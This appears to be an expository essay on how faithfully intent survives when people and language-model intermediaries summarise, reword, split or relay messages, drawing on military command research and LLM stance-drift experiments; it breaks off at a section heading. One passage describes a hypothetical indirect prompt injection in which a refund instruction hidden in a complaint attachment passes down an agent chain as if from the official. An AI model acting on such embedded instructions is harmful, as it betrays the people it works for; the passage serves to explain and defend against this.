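# How faithfully automated systems pass on human intent in human-machine teams

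## What it means to pass on intent faithfully

Intent is what a person wants achieved and why, including the limits on how others may achieve it. In a team, the person whose intent it is (the sender) must convey it to the person who will act on it (the recipient), and often the two never speak. A letter or an e-mail carries the sender's words unchanged. Much newer software acts as an automated intermediary, which means that it changes, selects or directs messages. For example, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can shorten a long order to a paragraph, soften a blunt request, split one request into six tasks, or choose who receives it. Fidelity is how closely what arrives matches what the sender meant, in content, in force and in the action it leads to.

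### Intent, instructions and plans

Suppose a flood coordinator sends a field supervisor this order: "Keep the north road open until the hospital is evacuated; do not breach the levee without the county engineer's approval." The words are a message, which anyone can copy, store or forward. They contain one instruction to do something and one to refrain from something. The coordinator presumably also has a plan, with ambulances leaving in some sequence and sandbags at certain points. The intent is the purpose behind all of this, which is to get the patients out and to have an engineer's judgement before anyone cuts the levee. If a step in the plan becomes impossible, the plan fails, but the intent should still guide the supervisor because it includes what the step was for.

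The distinction matters to armies because orders go out of date while subordinates are still carrying them out. The US Army's doctrine manual *Operations* (1993), quoted in Captain Joel Dotterer's *Commander's Intent*, defines the commander's intent as "a concise expression of the purpose of the operation" that "describes the desired end state". The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over. Soldiers two levels of command below have to understand both the purpose and the end state so that they can keep working towards success when the plan no longer applies.

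That wording doesn't specify a method, and officers find it hard to leave method out. Dotterer complained that company commanders on exercises issued such long guidance as "intent" that it blurred the line between intent and the outline of how the units would do the job. Holder (2017), in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reviewed the idea for the US Army Research Laboratory to work out what a robot would have to understand to work with soldiers. He argues that intent, unlike a plan, leaves open how to reach the end state, and that understanding it is different from just following commands. He also reports an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements that set priorities among things like risk and cost. The statements that set priorities led to more shared interpretation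 and better adaptation. For the flood, that would favour "patients before property" over a list of sandbag positions.

In *Command Intent*, edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), Colonel Bernd Horn describes a case that shows the difference in practice. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the UN mission in Rwanda heard reports of mass killings in the southeast of the country. He was short of troops, so he sent one platoon, fewer than 40 soldiers, to reassure the population by its presence and to check whether the reports were true. Nobody told the platoon how to do this. Most of the villages were deserted, so detailed instructions for reassuring the inhabitants would have been useless. The soldiers patrolled so continuously that local commanders believed there were one or two companies in the area, and people began to come back. Horn advocates this style of command, but his account does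 show soldiers acting on the purpose of their order in a situation the order had not described.

It is less settled whether intent needs its own written paragraph. *Short Bursts*, a 2025 article in the Canadian Army Journal, argues against writing one. According to the article, the practice has little precedent in Canadian or Allied doctrine before the 1990s, and notable commanders in the big battles of the twentieth century never wrote such paragraphs because they didn't need to. This is an objection to the format, since those commanders still had intent and their subordinates somehow knew it. That raises the question of how much of an order's meaning was ever in its words.

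### What the sender leaves unsaid

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, split intent into an explicit and an implicit part. Explicit intent is what people communicate openly, in written and spoken orders and in the questions and answers around them. Implicit intent is the absorbed knowledge, habits, values and expectations that shape how people read an order. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, in their chapter of the volume that Stouffer and Farley edited, describe how Pigeau and McCann arranged the two in a pyramid. Explicit intent is the small tip. The layers beneath it are expectations from personal experience, then from military training and tradition, and finally from the wider culture. Each layer is broader and supposedly more influential than the one above.

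The chapter reports that no prior evidence was found that influence follows the pyramid's orderly pattern. It also notes that the layers overlap, since a culture creates its army and also shapes the people who join it. The basic distinction doesn't depend on the pyramid, and it has better support from research on what psychologists call common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that two speakers share and rely on when they leave things out. Numerous experiments support that idea, though few took place in large organisations.

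The flood order has many such omissions. It doesn't specify which road counts as the north road, whether approval over the telephone is enough, or whether the crew should risk drowning to keep the road passable. A supervisor with ten years in the county knows all of this and would find it odd to see it spelled out. A volunteer from two counties away wouldn't know it, so she would understand less from the same 20 words.

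The chapter also describes an ideal statement of intent, one that would have let subordinates do everything the battle turned out to demand without any further exchange with their commander. Even this ideal assumes the training and common knowledge of its time, so a text is sufficient only for a particular kind of reader, which matters for any test of fidelity. A language model may have picked up a lot of general culture from its training text, but it has no information about this county's last flood unless someone supplies it.

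### Four things an intermediary can do to a message

An intermediary can shorten a message, reword it, divide it into parts or redirect it. None of these operations is a fault in itself, and a coordinator with forty orders to issue may badly want someone to shorten them. The problem is drift, a change of meaning between sender and recipient that nobody chose. Each operation can cause drift in a different way.

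Shortening an instruction can lose its reasons and conditions, because they look like detail. Horn gives an example involving only people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he was commanding a battalion under a vague order to be ready to move, and he gave his company commanders a full set of orders covering the situation, probable tasks, likely locations and how much notice to expect. Months later he saw the orders that one platoon commander, who had received all this through a company commander, had issued to his sections. They were three lines long: no idea what's happening, be prepared to move, could be anywhere doing security-type tasks. Two people had passed the orders on, both presumably trying to help. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar claim about software. When a text is longer than a model can take in at once, the model's internal workings determine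 what is dropped, and they don't follow human judgements of importance. The paper states this as a premise, not a measured result.

Rewording an instruction can change its force even when it keeps every topic. For example, "coordinate any breach with the engineer" may sound like a politer version of "do not breach without approval", but it no longer requires approval. Rewording can also replace a precise technical term with a less exact everyday word.

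Dividing a message can break the links between its parts. Software for complex tasks often has an orchestrator, a model that splits a request and gives the pieces to other models, called subagents. Suppose a request is to keep the north road open, contact the county engineer, and only then prepare the levee for a possible breach. If the orchestrator gives each task to a different subagent, each instruction may be accurate, but none includes the rule that the levee work must wait until the engineer has been contacted.

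When an intermediary passes on a message, much of its meaning may be lost even if the text is unchanged, because the new reader may not share the background the sender relied on. The new reader may also lack the authority to act, or be unable to tell who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an Indian official uses a chain of software agents to handle citizens' complaints. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. By the time the instruction reaches an agent further down the chain, it is part of a summary, and nothing distinguishes it from the official's own wishes.

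### Content, force and action

A model preparing a morning briefing might condense the coordinator's order as follows: "Priorities are access on the north road, the hospital evacuation and the levee, where the county engineer's approval is relevant to any breach."

Content fidelity, the most basic level, is whether each thing the sender mentioned is still there. The summary does well on this, since it mentions the road, hospital, evacuation, levee, engineer and approval. Many people would pass it on without checking it further.

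The next level is force, meaning whether a requirement still binds. The original contained a binding condition, a requirement that forbids an action until someone meets it. In this case, it forbade breaching the levee without approval. The summary describes the approval only as "relevant", which could mean a veto, a courtesy call or a form to file afterwards. The summary also drops the word "until", which had made the road a means to the evacuation and set the point at which the crew could let the road go. Road, hospital and levee now have equal rank. Force is strictly speaking part of content, but we should treat it separately because a check on topics, the easiest check to run, cannot detect its loss. Force can also increase. "Never breach the levee" would be a distortion too, since it removes the exception that the coordinator had allowed.

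Then the north road floods. The sender did not foresee this when giving the order, so fidelity is now judged at the level of action, by whether the recipient does what the sender would want.

A supervisor who has the original can no longer carry out the first instruction, but he knows that the road was for the hospital, so he looks for high-clearance trucks, boats or another route, and tells the coordinator. If a breach might drain the road, he asks the engineer and leaves the levee alone until she answers. A supervisor who has only the summary sees three priorities, one of which is now in trouble. Breaching the levee might restore the road and speed up the evacuation. He addresses every item on his list by leaving the engineer a voicemail, since her approval is relevant, and starting to dig without waiting for her answer.

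The case is harder if the engineer's telephone is dead and water is entering the wards. The order as written still forbids a breach, but whether the coordinator would still want it to depends on why she asked for approval. She surely would if a breach would flood a housing estate, but perhaps not if she was worried about repair costs. Her order doesn't include the reason, so the supervisor couldn't work out what she would want even from a perfect copy of it. He should probably treat the condition as binding and try to find someone with the authority to lift it, because the coordinator may have known about a danger that he can't see. But that is a judgement about implicit intent, and only she could confirm it.

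Success or failure at one of the three levels does not guarantee the same result at the others. An experienced supervisor might get the bad summary and still act correctly, because everyone in that county knows not to touch the levee without the engineer. A newcomer might get the full order and freeze when the road floods. Each level needs its own evidence. Comparing the two texts is enough to check content. Checking force requires asking readers what they think they may do. Checking action requires putting recipients in a situation the order did not cover and asking the sender to judge their response, as in an experiment with US battalion commanders that Holder recounts.

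### How losses build up over several handoffs

A message may pass through several stages on its way. A handoff is the text or record that one stage gives the next, and a relay chain is a series of handoffs in which each stage works from the output of the one before. If every handoff loses the same share e of the intent, independently of the others, then 1 − e is left after one handoff and (1 − e)² after two. After k handoffs the loss is

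1 − (1 − e)^k

Darapaneni and colleagues apply this to chains of software agents with e = 0.03. Five handoffs then lose 14.1 per cent of the intent and ten lose 26.3 per cent. These losses are slightly less than 15 and 30 per cent because each handoff loses 3 per cent of the intent that remains.

The 3 per cent is an illustration, as the book makes clear. In a companion calculation in a later chapter, drift reaches 34 per cent after eight handoffs, or about 5 per cent per handoff. At that rate, ten handoffs would lose 40 per cent. The formula shows how fast small losses build up, but it doesn't give the rate.

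It is also unclear what a share of intent would be. The book starts with the probability that a handoff preserves the intent, then treats the result as the share of intent lost. For a binding condition, only the probability makes sense. The engineer's veto either reaches the supervisor as a veto or it doesn't, so 14.1 per cent would mean that about one chain in seven drops it.

Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same model, or several models with similar training, handles every stage. Phrasing that causes one stage to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. If ten handoffs each fail on 3 per cent of messages, the chain fails on 3 per cent when every stage fails on the same messages, and on 30 per cent when every stage fails on different ones. Independence gives 26.3 per cent, near the top of that range, so the formula may considerably overstate the loss for stages that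 share weaknesses. A shared cause can also raise losses above what the usual rate suggests. Darapaneni and colleagues, discussing a related model of agents that exceed their authority, note that a single adversary who controls what enters the chain would break the independence assumption.

It is no safer to assume that e, the loss rate per handoff, is constant. The same paper expects the handoff from a human to the first agent to be the best governed, and the handoffs between agents the worst. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also assumes, by analogy with chaos theory, that small deviations grow from stage to stage, which would make e rise along the chain. It is just as easy to imagine e falling, because the first summary strips out everything subtle and leaves text so plain that later stages can hardly damage it. A five-stage chain that loses 11 per cent at the first handoff and 1 per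 cent at each of the other four has an average loss of 3 per cent and a total loss of 14.5 per cent, close to the 14.1 per cent that a constant 3 per cent rate would produce. Someone who assumed a constant rate would spread repairs evenly over the five handoffs, even though most of the damage happens at the first. Only measurements of actual chains can show which pattern holds.

### What a later stage cannot recover

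The formula has no term for repair, and one might hope that a capable model late in the chain could undo the damage of an earlier one. A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets the limit. Write S for the sender's intent, X for the handoff that a stage receives and Z for the handoff it produces. If the stage sees X and has no other source of information about S, then

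I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I(S; X), the mutual information between S and X, is how much reading X reduces uncertainty about S, measured in bits. A stage that sees only the previous handoff cannot add information about what the sender wanted. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) has a looser version of this: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

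In the flood order, suppose the only open question is whether the engineer has a veto or merely gives advice, and an outsider thinks both equally likely. The original order removes this one bit of uncertainty, so I(S; X) is one bit. Suppose also that the model that wrote the briefing would have used the phrase "approval is relevant" in either case. Then reading the briefing leaves the outsider as unsure as before, and I(S; Z) is zero. The information stays at zero for every later stage that works from the briefing alone, however capable that stage is.

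Some real systems meet this condition by design. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) sets up three agents in a row. A Collector reads the original text and writes a neutral report. An Evaluator sees only that report and writes an assessment. A Decider sees only the assessment and assigns a label, so it can at best guess what the Collector left out.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) shows that the best possible decision from the full context is at least as good as the best possible one from a summary, because anyone who has the full context could write the summary and then do whatever its reader would have done. The paper is about finding correct answers to questions, not conveying a person's wishes, but the same argument applies to both.

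That argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models and real people make poor use of long documents. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that when a reader uses the full text badly enough, a well-made handoff can serve that reader better, although it contains no more information. Their tests gave a single model and a sequence of models the same budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process. With 500 tokens for reasoning, on questions that require four linked facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 38.3 per cent correctly alone and 33.2 per cent as a sequence. On another set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as a sequence, with 66.0 per cent correct compared with 60.0 per cent alone. Tran and Kiela conclude that the single model is the better default. A tired supervisor at four in the morning may still do better with a good summary than with nine pages of orders.

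The inequality measures information in bits, which are a poor guide to consequences. A summary can retain nearly all the information in the coordinator's orders and still omit the one clause that keeps a neighbourhood from flooding. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a recipient uses the information it receives. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three failures: a form of message may be unable to hold what the task needs, an agent may not identify and send the relevant evidence, or the recipient may misuse the evidence it has.

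A stage can repair a loss if it has other sources of information. If it also has knowledge K of the sender or the situation, the limit on what it can convey rises from I(S; X) to I(S; X, K), the information in the handoff and that knowledge together. *PACE* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of agents. Messages between agents can add information only when some of them hold evidence that others lack, though even when all have received the same context, the extra computation may help a limited model reach a better answer. In the flood, a model with access to the county's emergency plan might read that every breach needs the engineer's signature and change "relevant" back to "required". A model without the plan could produce the same sentence from general knowledge of levees, and the supervisor could not tell from the text which had happened.

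## How well intent travels between people without a machine

In their foreword to the volume that Stouffer and Farley edited, Pigeau and McCann report that commanders, who rarely doubt that intent matters, ask how they can be sure others have inferred it correctly. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested this with four active-duty battalions. He described the results for fellow officers in a 2000 *Military Review* article, *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) gives a fuller account for researchers.

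In the experiment, one officer and his staff conveyed their intent in a written order, and the researchers recorded what the officer who received it decided to do. There was no automated intermediary, so the experiment serves as a human baseline. Some of the intent lost when a language model relays it would probably be lost without the model too.

### Two weeks of planning and two surprises

A battalion has several hundred soldiers and is divided into companies. Shattuck used two armour battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and a ground cavalry squadron, which is a unit at the same level. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that the research was about intent. The company commanders had heard only that the exercise would give the battalion practice in writing orders, so they had no special reason to study the intent paragraph.

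Each battalion commander received an order from a brigade, the next level up, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The order came with maps and overlays and drew on an actual scenario from the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground in California. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of his intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders. Each then gave a back-brief, in which he explained to the battalion commander his plan for carrying out the order. These conditions were generous, since few people who get an instruction at work have a week to study it and a meeting with the sender afterwards.

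An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from carrying out their assigned mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the other, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the plan no longer applied but the intent did, and the researchers judged that the battalion commander's statement contained enough to guide a response.

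The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then responded to the same reports, thinking aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged each response against what he had expected. Former battalion commanders also watched, as neutral observers, and commented on how intent had worked in each unit.

### Seventeen matches, or eleven

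In each of four battalions, four company commanders responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes in all. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 episodes (53 per cent). The researchers then reviewed the recorded reasoning and discounted six of these, leaving 11 (34 per cent of the 32).

Three of the six matches were coincidences. The company commanders stayed where they were, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because they had misread the information in front of them. Only their thinking aloud revealed this. Similarly, a flood supervisor who leaves the levee alone because he hasn't noticed the water rising has obeyed the coordinator, but his behaviour wouldn't show that he had missed the point.

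In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had given, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

It makes sense to discount the coincidences if the question is whether intent got through. Discounting the "right lines" cases is much harder to justify, because the sender himself looked at a different course of action and recognised his purpose in it. Removing only the coincidences leaves 14 of the 32, or 44 per cent, which seems fairer than either published figure.

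The 44 per cent figure may be too low. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, argues that the experiment measured agreement with the sender's own solution. In *Mission Command*, Stewart (2009) uses a distinction drawn by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who study command. Some armies treat intent as a guide to one particular solution ("problem solving"), while others treat it as a boundary within which subordinates find their own ("problem bounding"). Shattuck's battalion commanders had to compare each response with the one they would have chosen. Nobody asked them whether the 15 responses that didn't match were still within their intent, and Stewart suspects that some were. For example, a supervisor who found high-clearance trucks when the coordinator expected boats would still get the patients out.

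The stricter test has some merit, because units that fight side by side have to predict each other, and two decisions that each respect the commander's purpose can still interfere with each other. Shattuck cites the Israeli campaign in Sinai in 1956, when Moshe Dayan gave his brigades great independence and little coordination. At one point, a brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Stewart accepts that similar thinking across levels of command helps coordination, but worries that it also suppresses the subordinate's creativity. A mismatch therefore matters more when the recipient's work is closely tied to other people's.

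A subordinate's answer that differed from the commander's might also have been the better one. The battalion commanders stated their preferences in advance, so they couldn't adjust their intent to fit what they saw on the tape, but those preferences could still have been wrong. Nobody fought the battle out, even in simulation, so the experiment can't show whether a different answer was a misunderstanding or an improvement. Independent judges could have helped by scoring every response on whether it served the stated purpose and respected the stated limits. The neutral observers provided commentary, but neither account reports a score from them.

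The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the 34 per cent would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. The true uncertainty must be wider because the episodes weren't independent. Each company commander answered twice, and eight episodes in each battalion depended on a single intent statement, so one badly written paragraph could have affected a quarter of the data.

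I think the most important gap is the lack of a comparison group. No company commanders faced the same reports with the intent paragraph removed, and none were brought in from another battalion who had never met the sender. Three coincidental matches in 32 suggest that there were few enough sensible options for people to agree by luck. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much of the agreement, if any, the intent statement produced.

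### What the company commanders did with the order

The researchers sorted the company commanders' taped remarks into six kinds: requests for information, the state of friendly and enemy forces, the procedures in the order, the intent, the course of action, and coordination with others. The commanders whose decisions matched began by working out where everyone was. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving.

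Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some also stuck to procedure when the situation was plainly new. They would not deviate from their assigned mission after a major event on an adjacent part of the battlefield, even though it endangered the battalion's larger aim. A few put off acting until they had more information. Others had been told about enemy movements but left them out of their picture of the battle. One decided to reposition his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit it in the flank while it moved.

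That last error was a misjudgment of how long it takes to move a company, and the officer may have made it while understanding perfectly what his commander wanted. The headline figure therefore combines failures to receive the intent with failures to act competently on it, and neither account gives counts that would let us separate them. Differences in competence also complicate the finding that successful commanders referred to the intent. Consulting it may have helped them, or the more able officers may have been the ones who consulted it.

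Some mismatches came from the language of the order. Battalion and company commanders sometimes disagreed about the meaning of terms that Army doctrine defines. Shattuck gives "delay" as an example of a word that could lead a subordinate to a wrong decision if the two commanders understood it differently. People who have been through the same schools have little reason to ask each other what such a word means.

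The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between that time and success. If much of intent is implicit, as Pigeau and McCann hold, officers who had served longer would be expected to do better. But sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even the officer who had arrived only a week earlier shared the Army's training with his commander, and that training may have supplied most of the common ground.

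### Why the back-brief did not catch the mismatches

All 16 company commanders had explained their plans to the man whose intent they were meant to follow. Despite any corrections he made then, he later judged that nearly half of their responses did not match his own.

Timing explains much of this. A back-brief takes place before the operation, while everyone still has the sender's picture of events in mind. A company commander can build a sound plan from the tasks in the order, present it well and win approval without having thought hard about what the tasks are for. The commander needs the purpose only once the plan has failed, and by then the circumstances in which the sender wrote it no longer hold. Shattuck and Woods describe this as intent that one person communicates at one time and in one context, and another must interpret at a different time and in a different context.

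A back-brief therefore tests the recipient's plan rather than his understanding of the intent, which is tested when something unforeseen happens. A readback, in which the recipient only repeats the instruction, tests less than either. In the flood, too, the supervisor could have an acceptable plan without understanding its purpose. He might explain exactly where his crew will put the sandbags to keep the north road open, and the coordinator would approve. She would find out whether he knew what the road was for by asking what he'd do if it went under water. Shattuck and Woods similarly recommend checking understanding by placing the intent in hypothetical situations.

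Back-briefs may still be useful. Every company in the experiment gave one, so we can't tell how many more mismatches there would have been without them. They presumably also catch plans that are wrong from the start, which the experiment didn't test for.

Unforeseen situations are too common for a sender to ignore. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study by Roth, Bennett and Woods in which an intelligent machine guided technicians through problems. In 78 per cent of cases, the correct path to a solution departed from the prepared one. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge they needed to reach the goal. The company commanders made both mistakes.

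### What commanders write under the heading of intent

Part of the trouble may lie in the written statement itself. Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, collected 97 intent statements from US Army commanders. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Army doctrine asked for concise statements, but the longest were the length of an essay.

Stewart describes Klein's analysis of the content of 35 such statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center. Klein broke the statements into short passages and sorted these under seven headings, such as the purpose of the mission, the desired outcome and the sequence of the plan. The desired outcome appeared in 34 of the 35 statements. The higher-level purpose appeared in only eight, although Army practice expected commanders to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the text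 gave details of the plan that were already elsewhere in the order.

Klein suspected that the exercise might explain the missing purposes, because nobody was playing the division or corps above the brigade. Stewart offers a cultural explanation, that soldiers with little freedom in how they do a job don't much need to know what it is for. He points to a survey by A. D. Firth, who asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 per cent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent, and the rest divided about equally between task and purpose. The survey gives Stewart's explanation some support, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how people write orders, and he calls his interpretation speculative.

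Shattuck quotes in full an intent statement by a brigade commander who was proud of how clear his statements were. It is a long paragraph of objectives, avenues of approach and artillery fires. It gave every subordinate unit a task, so a unit that failed at its task would automatically have failed the intent. At a later briefing in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander pointed to one thing that had to go right and said that otherwise another task force would not get through.

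Shattuck thinks the spoken reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent, which seems right because it gave one priority and the reason for it. If the task became impossible, the battalion commander would know to look for another way to get the other force through. This is an anecdote, since nobody tested whether he understood the spoken reply better. The exchange also depended on a subordinate willing to ask in front of others and a sender who was there to answer.

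The battalion commanders in the experiment were often very specific about method in their statements, a habit Dotterer also criticized in company commanders. Shattuck and Woods add an explanation of why this fails, comparing intent to directions through a space of possible situations. A detailed method marks out a single path from the start to the end state, with detours only around obstacles the planners expected. If an unexpected obstacle blocks the path, the recipient has no directions. A statement that describes the end state and the limits marks out a region instead, and the recipient can cross it by any route the ground allows.

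### Practising for the unforeseen

Shattuck describes four steps in passing on intent: the sender formulates and communicates it, and the recipient interprets it and carries it out. He writes that Army schools taught officers to formulate intent but gave them virtually no chance to practise the other three steps. He proposed turning his experiment into a training exercise that a battalion or brigade could run itself with a video camera and a television.

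The exercise begins as the experiment did: the commander receives an order from above and issues his own, and his subordinates write their orders and brief them back to him. Shattuck then has the executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, write three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded beyond expectation but the intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on tape about what he would expect each subordinate to do, and the subordinates reason aloud on a separate tape about what they would do and why. They all then watch the recordings together, and the executive officer moderates.

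His job is to compare the reasoning as well as the decisions. Two officers may give the same answer but use a doctrinal term differently, or one may rely too heavily on the written order. The joint viewing also fixes a weakness in the experiment, because a subordinate whose answer differs can explain it, and the commander may find that he prefers that answer or that his own statement was at fault.

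Shattuck predicts that the method would dramatically improve performance, but he gives no measurements of units before and after it. He relies instead on the opinions of the four battalion commanders, who all said that taking part was worthwhile and taught them a lot. The evidence that the method can find misunderstandings is much stronger, since the experiment revealed many of them.

He saw the exercise as part of what he called imparting presence. A commander can't be everywhere, so he should develop his subordinates' decision-making until they respond as he would if he could see what they see. The commander does this from his first day in command by stating what he values and rewarding it, setting limits on how subordinates may do a job, explaining how he reached his decisions, and talking with them often, on and off duty. He also learns whom he can trust with more latitude.

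The advice is plausible, but the experiment lends it little support. If presence builds up through contact, officers with 21 months under the same commander should have done better than those with a few weeks, but they didn't. Perhaps their commanders had spent the time badly. The experiment didn't test the advice directly, because it didn't compare commanders who worked at imparting presence with commanders who didn't.

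### Later experiments

Later researchers tested whether people understood intent without relying on the sender's judgement. In October 2006 the Singapore Armed Forces and the US Army Research Laboratory ran a simulated peace-enforcement operation with a coalition headquarters and two brigades. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (*Interpreting Commander's Intent*, 2007) asked participants whether statements about the situation and the commander's intent were true or false, and how confident they were in each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's wish to avoid civilian casualties.

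The researchers scored the answers with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which shows how well someone tells true statements from false ones, whatever their general readiness to say "true". If H is the share of true statements a person accepts, F is the share of false statements the person accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The researchers compared two groups using a score on which guessing earns zero. One group had e-mail, text chat, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. The other also had video conferencing, internet voice calls, shared document editing, whiteboards and maps. The researchers expected the group with more tools to do better, but it scored 0.49 and the other group scored 1.35. For someone who favours neither answer, those scores correspond to about 60 and 75 per cent correct.

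The tools may not explain the difference between the groups. Two-thirds of the group with the simpler tools had served in peace or reconstruction operations, compared with 18 per cent of those in the other group who answered the question. The groups also had different commanders. The commander of the group with the simpler tools had a stronger presence in his headquarters, and he gave one officer the sole job of making sure that everyone understood his intent, through meetings and direct e-mails to the brigades. That officer may have improved understanding more than any whiteboard could. The researchers also based some of the statements on what each commander said during the exercise, so the two groups' questions may not have been equally hard.

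The wording of the intent itself has been studied less. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues in which priorities worked better than prescribed actions. *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* reports another experiment, in which teams in a gaming environment received one of two intent statements. Teams whose statement expressed the goal in authoritative terms did significantly better on measures of team process. The proposed explanation is that people remember such a goal more explicitly, which helps a team form a common picture of its task. But process measures describe how a team works together, which it can do smoothly while pursuing something the commander didn't want.

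True-or-false statements are also limited because they test whether people recognise the intent when they are shown it, whereas Shattuck's company commanders had to think of it unprompted and turn it into a decision. The confidence ratings from Singapore are still useful. They did not differ significantly between the two groups, although one group understood the situation and the intent much better than the other. A commander who asked both headquarters whether they were sure of his intent would have got about the same answer from each.

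## When one model writes the message and another reads it for the recipient

The company commanders in Shattuck's study often failed to do what their battalion commander wanted, but they had at least read an order that he and his staff wrote. In an office today, a manager may type one line into an e-mail assistant and send the three paragraphs it produces, and the employee may read only another assistant's summary of them.

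Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested how well one simple part of a message, the sender's position on a question, survives when one model writes the message and another reads it. No people took part in the main experiment. A program assigned the position at the start, and a model named the position it found at the end. The results therefore cover only the machine part of the path from sender to recipient.

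### From a position to an argument and back

Each trial starts with a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances on a Likert scale: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. A model receives the proposition and a letter that stands for the stance, and writes a matching argument of at most 100 words. It must not name the stance. The same model, with no record of the first step, then reads the argument and picks the stance that fits it best.

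Liu and colleagues took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics and ran 100 trials for each starting stance, which makes 56,000 arguments for each of nine models.

The results for one proposition fill a table of five rows and five columns, called a transition matrix. Each row stands for the stance the sender started with, and each column for the stance that the reading step reported. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that stance i comes out as stance j, so every row adds up to 1. If every stance always survived, the diagonal entries, where the two stances are the same, would all be 1 and the rest would be 0. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal:

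SPR = [T(1,1) + T(2,2) + T(3,3) + T(4,4) + T(5,5)] / 5

For a model's overall score, this is averaged over the 112 propositions. A model that picked stances at random would score 0.2.

### Moderate positions come out strong

No model scored above 0.7 with the default prompts. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.686 and GPT-3.5-turbo worst at 0.438. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, scored 0.593, which is the average of its rates for the five stances:

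(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

GPT-5.4 almost never lost a strong stance but preserved a moderate one only about one time in seven. The two moderate stances account for 84 per cent of its total loss. The table shows what each stance became.

| Sender's stance | Preserved | Same side, stronger | Same side, weaker | Opposite side | Neutral to either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
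| Agree strongly | 0.996 | – | 0.002 | 0.002 | – |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 | – | 0.076 | – |
| Neutral | 0.703 | – | – | – | 0.297 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 | – | 0.001 | – |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | – | 0.008 | 0.011 | – |

Liu and colleagues call it polarization when a moderate stance comes out as the strong stance on the same side, deviation from neutrality when a neutral stance comes out as a position for or against, and flipping when a stance comes out on the opposite side. For GPT-5.4, polarization affected 32.8 per cent of all messages, deviation from neutrality 5.9 per cent and flipping 1.8 per cent. These shares assume that all five stances are equally common. Only the two moderate stances can be polarized, so 32.8 per cent of all messages means 82 per cent of the moderate ones.

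Across the nine models, polarization affected 12.2 to 32.8 per cent of messages, deviation from neutrality 1.6 to 13.7 per cent, and flipping 0.5 to 18.0 per cent. Polarization was the most common of the three for seven models, and flipping was for the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and gemma-3n-E4B (a small Google model). Some models have quite different weaknesses from GPT-5.4. For example, Llama-4-Maverick preserved "disagree" 64 per cent of the time, but turned "disagree strongly" into some form of agreement 34 per cent of the time.

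People at work often hold moderate positions, so an SPR that weights all five stances equally may be too high. If 30 per cent of senders were neutral, 25 per cent held each moderate position and 10 per cent held each strong one, GPT-5.4's SPR would fall from 0.59 to 0.48.

The SPR counts a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly" as a complete failure, just like a shift to "disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues answer that the strict rate is a baseline that requires no assumptions about how bad each error is, and that anyone who wants to penalise large shifts more can do so from the same matrix. We can do a simple version of this with their figures by checking only whether the message stayed for, neutral or against. The polarized messages then count as successes, and GPT-5.4's rate rises to 0.923, compared with 0.954 for GPT-4.1 and 0.683 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

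Which rate matters depends on what the recipient does with the message. Suppose the message turns a deputy's mild "yes" to an early evacuation into a passionate one. This does no harm if the flood coordinator is only counting votes. It could do a lot of harm if she has to decide whose advice to override, because she can't tell a deputy who would happily give way from one who thinks people will die.

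### Attempts to repair the drift

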